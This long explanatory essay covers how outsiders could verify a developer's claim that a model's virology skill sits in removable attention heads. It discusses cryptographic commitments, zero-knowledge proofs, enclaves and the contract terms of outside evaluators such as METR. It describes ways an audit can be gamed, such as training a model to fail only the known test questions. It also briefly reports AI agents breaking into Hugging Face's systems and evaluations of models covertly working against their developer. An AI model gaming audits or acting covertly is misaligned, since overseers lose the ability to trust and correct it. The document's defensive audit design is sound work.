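The developer can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed weights gave a stated result. Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose the developer says that A × B = C, where A, B and C are grids. The outsider can pick a random column of numbers, r, and check whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. For grids of 8,192 by 8,192, the full multiplication takes about 550 billion small multiplications, and the check takes about 200 million. If C is wrong, the check will almost certainly fail. In an actual proof,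 commitments hide the grids, and the outsider runs checks of this general kind on the hidden numbers.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended such proofs to training. The developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. This keeps the data and weights secret, but not the architecture. It could in principle solve one of the worst problems with filtered baselines, because a developer could prove that it had trained the baseline on the same data minus the labelled virology texts, without showing anyone the data. The proof would not establish whether the labels were right.

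That use is some way off. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues worked with simple recommender systems and image classifiers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, still says researchers are beginning to formalise and prototype proofs of training. It highlights a system called Kaizen for its better way of combining the proofs for many training steps. Other researchers are working on proofs of training for large language models, as in *zkLLMPoT* (2026).

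Proofs about a finished model are more advanced. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove in under 15 minutes that one complete run of a language model with 13 billion parameters was computed correctly. That is fast for a cryptographic proof, but an ordinary run of such a model takes seconds at most.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where people want evidence they can recheck later without trusting any hardware. It prefers attested hardware where everyone trusts the chip maker. Checking a published localisation claim is quite similar to an occasional audit, since the developer has to prove the claim only once for each version of the model.

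### One claim, from commitment to proof

The invented model from earlier has a thousand attention heads. Its developer says that a set of eight of them, S, holds the model's skill at virology questions. The developer wants to prove this without revealing the weights or which heads are in S.

1. The developer publishes one commitment to the weights and another to the list of eight heads. It also publishes the exact claim, which is that setting the outputs of S to zero lowers the virology score by at least 30 points more than doing the same to random heads.
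2. The outsider then collects 1,500 virology questions that the developer hasn't seen, picks 20 random sets of eight heads, and sends both to the developer.
3. The developer runs the intact model on the questions, and then the model without S. It reports scores of 80% and 35%, with a proof that the committed weights gave both and that the heads it zeroed were the committed ones.
4. The developer does the same for the 20 random sets, which score 77% on average.
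5. The outsider checks every proof against the original commitments.

As in the earlier example, the net effect is 42 points, so the claim passes. The outsider has learned 22 scores and the model's architecture, but not which heads make up S.

Because the outsider doesn't know where S is, some of the random sets may include part of it. With 20 sets, there is about a 70% chance that at least one does. The parties must therefore agree in advance on a rule, such as replacing any shared head with the next one on a list, and the proof has to cover that rule too.

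Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, call this order of events "commit-sample-prove". They also give a formula for how many questions an outsider needs. If an outsider draws n questions at random from all the virology questions they might have asked, then:

chance that the score is off by more than δ ≤ 2 × e^(−2nδ²)

Here δ is the margin of error as a fraction, so 0.05 means five percentage points. Solving for n, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a larger error, gives these numbers:

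| Margin of error for one score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 380 |
| 5 points | about 1,500 |
| 2 points | about 9,500 |
| 1 point | about 38,000 |

A fall of 45 points is easy to confirm, probably with a few hundred questions. Specificity is much harder to confirm, because the outsider has to distinguish a one-point loss on general tasks from a four-point loss. The formula is cautious, and asking the same questions with and without S gives a more precise comparison than it predicts. Still, showing that S does little else takes far more evidence than showing that S matters.

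At 15 minutes a run, proving 1,500 answers in each of 22 versions of the model would take one machine almost a year. Short questions would take less time, and the work can be split across many machines, but the example model would take longer per run because it has about five times as many weights as the one zkLLM proved. A sensible compromise is to prove only the scores of the intact model and the model without S, which takes 3,000 runs, and to run the random controls in an enclave.

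### Why the commitment comes before the questions

If the developer sees the questions first, it can train S to answer those 1,500 questions and train the rest of the model to get them wrong. Removing S will then produce a large fall in the score, even though the model without S can still answer every other virology question. All the proofs will be valid, because the committed weights did give those scores. Luck and colleagues built models that exploit this weakness, including one that scored over 99% in an audit and less than 30% on fresh examples, and they judged six of nine published audit schemes to be at least partly vulnerable. Most of their attacks were on decision trees, with only preliminary results for neural networks, but the reasoning applies to any model that can memorise its test.

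A developer that left the weights alone could still cheat by choosing S after seeing the questions. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose eight heads from a thousand, and some of these sets will happen to matter more for one list of questions than for virology in general. If the developer searched for such a set, its result would be partly due to luck.

The same huge number makes the random controls trustworthy, because the developer can't prepare for whichever 20 sets the outsider picks after the weights are fixed. If the developer had known the sets before training finished, it could have trained the model not to rely on the heads in them, which would make S look special by comparison.

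The developer may worry about the opposite trick, in which an outsider makes S look ordinary by deliberately picking sets that include "universal heads", on which almost everything depends. Drawing the sets jointly prevents this. The developer commits to a random number, the outsider announces another, the developer reveals its own, and a fixed rule turns the sum into 20 sets of heads. Neither side can control which sets are drawn, provided the developer fails the test if it refuses to reveal its number.

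The right order doesn't help if the questions come from a public list such as WMDP, because the developer could have trained on the whole list before committing to anything. Reusing questions causes the same problem. In the proof described here, the developer sees all the questions to run the model on them, so the outsider needs a new set for the next model. An enclave can keep the questions secret, which is a strong reason to use one when good questions are scarce, as they probably are in advanced virology.

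### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that one set of weights gave certain scores, but someone reading "the virology module is off" on a product page wants to know more than that. Two fairly easy remedies are to publicly register the claim and every test of it before the test starts, and to let the outsider choose the tests, including what kind to run. The table shows how much they help.

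| Gap | Registration in advance | Tests chosen by the outsider | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers get other weights or settings | doesn't close it | don't close it | attestation or proofs for the answers customers receive |
| The test doesn't support the claim | stops the claim from growing afterwards | close much of it | retraining and a filtered baseline, for removal claims |
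| The developer dropped unfavourable runs | closes it for registered tests | close it for runs before the commitment | outsiders who are free to report |

Luck and colleagues describe how a developer could prove, for each answer it gives, that the answer came from the model it committed to. Each proof takes several minutes, so no chat service could prove every answer, and checking a random sample is more realistic. If a developer used different weights for 1% of its answers, checking 300 answers at random would have a 95% chance of exposing it. This works only if the developer is bound to each answer before it learns which ones the outsider will check.

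Attested hardware makes it practical to link every answer to the audited model. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, an enclave runs the audit and publishes a signed record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. Later, another enclave loads the model for customers and won't start if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score.

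Their prototype also shows how the audited model can differ from the full one. The enclave was too small for the full model, so they audited a compressed version, which scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the full model. Although an enclave can certify that the compressed version was made from the full model, it can't certify that removing S has the same effect in both.

For a model with removable modules, matching the weights isn't enough, because their hash is the same whether a module is on or off. The signed statement therefore has to include the module settings. It also has to include the system prompt, since hidden instructions could make an active module look inactive. Microsoft already runs a service that comes close to this. The service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant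 Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

Cryptography also can't show whether a test was the right one. In the compressed-sensing study, even a flawless proof that WMDP scores fell would not have shown that the heads probably handle multiple-choice questions in general. An outsider free to choose the tests could have added MMLU and found the mistake.

Testing a claim about removal would still require retraining and a filtered baseline, whatever questions were chosen. An enclave could handle the retraining if the two sides agreed on it. A zero-knowledge version would need a proof of training for both models, and even that wouldn't show that the baseline was fair. Luck and colleagues stress that the developer chooses the training data, and a proof that training followed the rules doesn't show whether someone picked the data to mislead.

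Unfavourable runs matter less before the developer commits to a candidate for S than afterwards. The developer may have privately tried a hundred candidates and chosen the best. If that one looked good only by chance, it will probably do worse on the outsider's new questions, so the private search does little harm.

A developer that has made a commitment can still leave out unfavorable runs. It could make 50 commitments to different versions of S and later mention only the one that passed. It could ask five outsiders to test the same claim and publish the best result. It could also abandon a test that was going badly, since the party hosting an enclave can switch it off. A public register prevents this if every commitment and every test gets an entry before the test begins, and if an unfinished test counts as a failure. The log that Schnabl and colleagues propose records results, so it would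 also need to record the start of each test. Even then, it would miss a test that the developer arranged with an outsider who had agreed to keep it secret.

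## Outside evaluators under contract

An outside evaluator's freedom to report a test depends on their contract with the developer. Usually the developer shows material it won't publish to a few evaluators, who promise to keep it secret and give the public their judgement. A contract could give them everything a localisation test needs, including the developer's records of failed attempts. But nobody else can repeat the work, so readers have to trust that the evaluators are competent and free to report bad news.

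### What the clauses decide

If a developer says its model's virology knowledge sits in one part of the model, S, the contract's scope determines whether the evaluator tests that claim or an easier one, such as whether the product refuses virology questions. The access terms determine whether the evaluator can ablate S, retrain the model and read the rule for labelling the training texts. Charnock and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

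The developer may also want to approve each evaluator by name and choose which employees the evaluators interview. Control over interviews matters a lot for localisation claims, because the quickest way to learn how many other parts the developer tried before S is to ask the people who tried them.

Outside evaluations also need funding. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked with most of the leading developers, relies on donations. It takes no payment for its assessments, though developers give it access to models and free tokens to run them. Other evaluators are commercial firms.

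Confidentiality clauses cover what evaluators learn and what they store on their computers. METR's policy, outlined in METR (2026), sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation, so that few of its staff know any one company's secrets.

The last two terms concern the finished report. A right to redact lets the developer remove passages, while a right of approval lets it stop publication. Approval does more damage. For example, suppose a test passes a false claim one time in five, and a developer hires five evaluators to test such a claim separately. There is a 67% chance that at least one passes it. A developer with a right of approval can publish that report and suppress the rest. If the developer can only redact, all five reports appear, and on average four contradict the claim.

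### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said developers shouldn't control how outside evaluators report their main findings. Within days, OpenAI also endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish.

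The companies worried that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both companies, so any such ban can apply only to individual staff.

Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

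Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wanted the right to approve newcomers, and Reuters had seen a contract under which evaluators can't publish a company's confidential information without its consent. OpenAI's account of its standard practice also doesn't fit a review from that summer, in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, though they expected more transparency in future.

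Evaluators wrote a public letter asking for, at a minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it.

### Anthropic's October terms

One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. A week later the company announced it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

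Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch story. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

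METR has the highest of three tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A removable virology module would fall within that subject, so the evaluator with the most relevant expertise currently needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

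### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The resources include model checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documentation.

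Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, which will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether existing safeguards would detect them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models during training.

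In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat, for example, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

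Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and chooses which of its employees the teams can speak to. It also reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

Apollo's publication terms are better than its access terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. The table compares these terms with the others.

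| Arrangement | What the developer can keep out of print | What the evaluator can tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier | the whole report | only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, two higher tiers | material in set categories | that they exist, and whether they were justified |
| OpenAI, summer review of monitoring | everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | nothing independently |
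| OpenAI, Apollo | confidential information | how they affect the conclusions |

### What the terms mean for a localisation claim

Published accounts of these agreements don't discuss localisation claims, so what follows is an inference. It depends on whether METR is denied access to model architecture or Anthropic may redact it from METR's reports, and news reports differ on this. One Reuters story says model architecture "will remain off limits" to METR, along with customer data and legally privileged material. An earlier version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, includes "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic may redact from METR's reports. UA.News also says architecture may be redacted.

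If METR can see the architecture but can't publish it, it can still run all the tests and report most of what matters. It could confirm Anthropic's statement that concepts become readable about 38% of the way through Claude's layers, without disclosing the number of layers. For a claim about eight virology heads, it could report the scores and state that it had compared the developer's list with the heads the software switched off, without identifying those heads.

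If METR can't see the architecture, it might still use an internal tool to compare "part A" with random parts, as users of a research interface could. But METR couldn't confirm that part A was eight attention heads rather than eight layers, or that the random parts were the same size. It would also struggle to notice an indexing error. METR could honestly report that removing the part had the predicted effect, but readers might wrongly conclude that it had confirmed the location.

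Such a ban would interfere less with checking a removal claim, because the retraining test doesn't require the evaluator to know where to look. The evaluator would still need some assurance that the module was gone.

The contract would also have to define "architecture". The number of layers is clearly part of it, and so is a module the developer designed. The positions of eight attention heads that became important during training are a fact about the weights, but a report that placed one of them in layer 62 would reveal that the model has at least 62 layers.

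OpenAI's list of resources looks more promising, because source code, checkpoints and training data are much of what a removal test needs. But each assessor gets only a selection for an agreed purpose, and none of the four announced purposes is to test a localisation claim. METR's access includes "sampling relevant checkpoints", which probably means generating text from saved versions of the model. This black-box access would let METR find when a behaviour appeared, but not which part of the model produces it.

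Goodfire has the most relevant skills and is the only one of the four whose announced task is to analyse model internals. It will publish findings, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's work. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire could still produce a good localisation test, but the public might hear about it only if Goodfire decides to publish it and OpenAI's terms allow that.

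Apollo's interview rule would also matter for a localisation test. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told an evaluator working under the same terms that the team had tried forty other parts before settling on S. The evaluator probably couldn't verify that without the developer's records. If the developer refused to attest to it, the evaluator could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn about the forty attempts.

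### How METR marks evidence that readers can't see

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public examples of how to report on secret evidence. The reviews cover what models might do rather than where capabilities or representations sit inside them, but readers face the same problem of how to use a conclusion without seeing all the evidence for it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR received the full and redacted versions of the report, an internal critique of it and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Early on, it sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on. It published the checklist but couldn't publish the answers.

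Anthropic asked METR to judge what kind of material the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons for them were sound, whether they were fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. METR found that the redactions were small, that the reasons were sound, and that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred. The marks reassured readers that Anthropic had cut nothing else.

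Two redactions were material to METR's assessment: an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details of the difference between Opus 4 and 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold both, but it had relied on redacted information to agree that the report's conclusion applied to Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic's published report mentioned that it had shared this information. Because a reasonable redaction can still remove something the conclusion needs, an evaluator should report separately on whether the redaction was reasonable and whether the conclusion depends on what was removed.

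The private exchange also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the issues in the draft. For METR's March 2026 review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. In a later update, METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

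In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says in one sentence that, except where noted, no redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions. This assurance is useful only if METR was free to report that redacted information was important. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's explanation that the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

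A much harder case came in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and included about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

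Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This work had begun in August, separately from the embedded arrangement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information rather than just a few categories. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

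METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A different team might therefore have reached a different answer from the same evidence. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

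Even so, METR told the public how close Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up from AI was to a factor of two, which the company's own report had not done. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

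### What a redacted report still has to state

A report on a localisation claim needs to give readers five things even if the developer removes most of the details. The table applies them to the hypothetical claim about eight virology heads.

| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The claim | Eight named attention heads hold most of the model's skill at virology questions, in the version whose commitment the developer published in May. |
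| The test | Switching off the heads lowered the score on 1,500 new questions from 80% to 35%. Switching off 20 random sets of eight lowered it to 77% on average. |
| The access refused | The evaluator could not retrain the model or see how many other sets the developer had tried. |
| The kind of material removed | The positions of the heads and the number of layers. |
| Whether it would change the conclusion | No. The evaluator checked that the software switched off the heads on the developer's list. |

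The third and fourth rows differ in whether the evaluator has seen the withheld material. The evaluator has seen anything the developer redacts, and can tell readers whether it matters. If the developer refuses access, neither the evaluator nor readers know what is missing. A statement that no important evidence was redacted therefore doesn't cover material the evaluator never saw. In this example, the evaluator can support the claim that the heads are necessary but can't say whether the model would quickly recover the skill without them.

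The evaluator should write the last row, whereas California's SB 53 has developers describe their own redactions. A plain "no" is enough if the removed material doesn't affect the conclusions. If it does, readers need to know which conclusion depends on it. For instance, if the scores on general tasks were redacted, readers might accept that the eight heads matter but doubt that they do little else.

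Sometimes an evaluator can't describe a redaction without revealing the secret. METR had this problem with some of the November redactions. In a localisation report, even "we removed the comparison between the two virology modules" would reveal that there were two. The evaluator might then have to say only that something material is missing, and readers should lower their confidence.

The permitted grounds for redaction also matter. When three outside groups studied data on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) could review their work only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. It told the researchers which categories of results it had altered or removed and why. Accuracy is the riskiest of these grounds, because a developer can sincerely believe that an unwelcome finding is inaccurate. If a developer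 disputes the accuracy of a localisation test, it would be better to publish its reply alongside the report than to edit the result.

### Whether invited evaluators can be independent

Critics object that developers choose their own evaluators and need not invite them back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" in the absence of uniform rules. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, even if nobody says so, that they give something up in return for privileged access.

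The best evidence for this objection comes from METR and Redwood themselves. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the two nonprofits investigated. OpenAI first planned to give them two days on site but eventually gave them six, over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They then edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

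The evaluators stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that concern about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. This admission, which they had a reason not to make, suggests that pressure can affect a report even when the developer never threatens anyone.

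At least one developer has kept inviting an evaluator that criticised it in public. In May 2026, METR published a review concluding that one section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access that August. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This record is better evidence of independence than a conflict-of-interest policy, though it involves only one evaluator and one developer, and outsiders cannot see what METR decided not to say.

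Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator that needs access to frontier models will always depend on the developers that grant it. Commercial evaluators have a further conflict of interest because a developer may be their customer or try to buy them. Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Donations avoid that conflict, but it isn't clear that they could support enough evaluators for the whole industry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs a viable business model.

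Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious about volunteering that an experiment failed.

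The teams may also be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams backed by decades of established process. METR and Redwood had so much material to read in the Hugging Face investigation that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

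This objection is strong for a review of everything a company does, but weaker for a localisation test. If the tools already existed, two or three people could check one list of attention heads in a few weeks by switching them off and comparing the scores. They would need much longer to search the rest of the model for a mechanism the developer hadn't mentioned, or the training data for mislabelled virology.

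Ajeya Cotra raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She thinks nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. The November assessment fits her description well, since even the people who saw the evidence were unsure how to combine it.

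A developer can reduce some of this difficulty by stating its localisation claim precisely. "Removing S lowers the virology score by at least 30 points more than removing random heads does" leaves an evaluator little to interpret. The developer could let two evaluators with separate contracts run that test on the same version of the model, each with its own questions, and publish their scores without its approval. If the scores conflicted, readers would know that something was wrong with the claim or with one of the tests, even if they never learned where S was.
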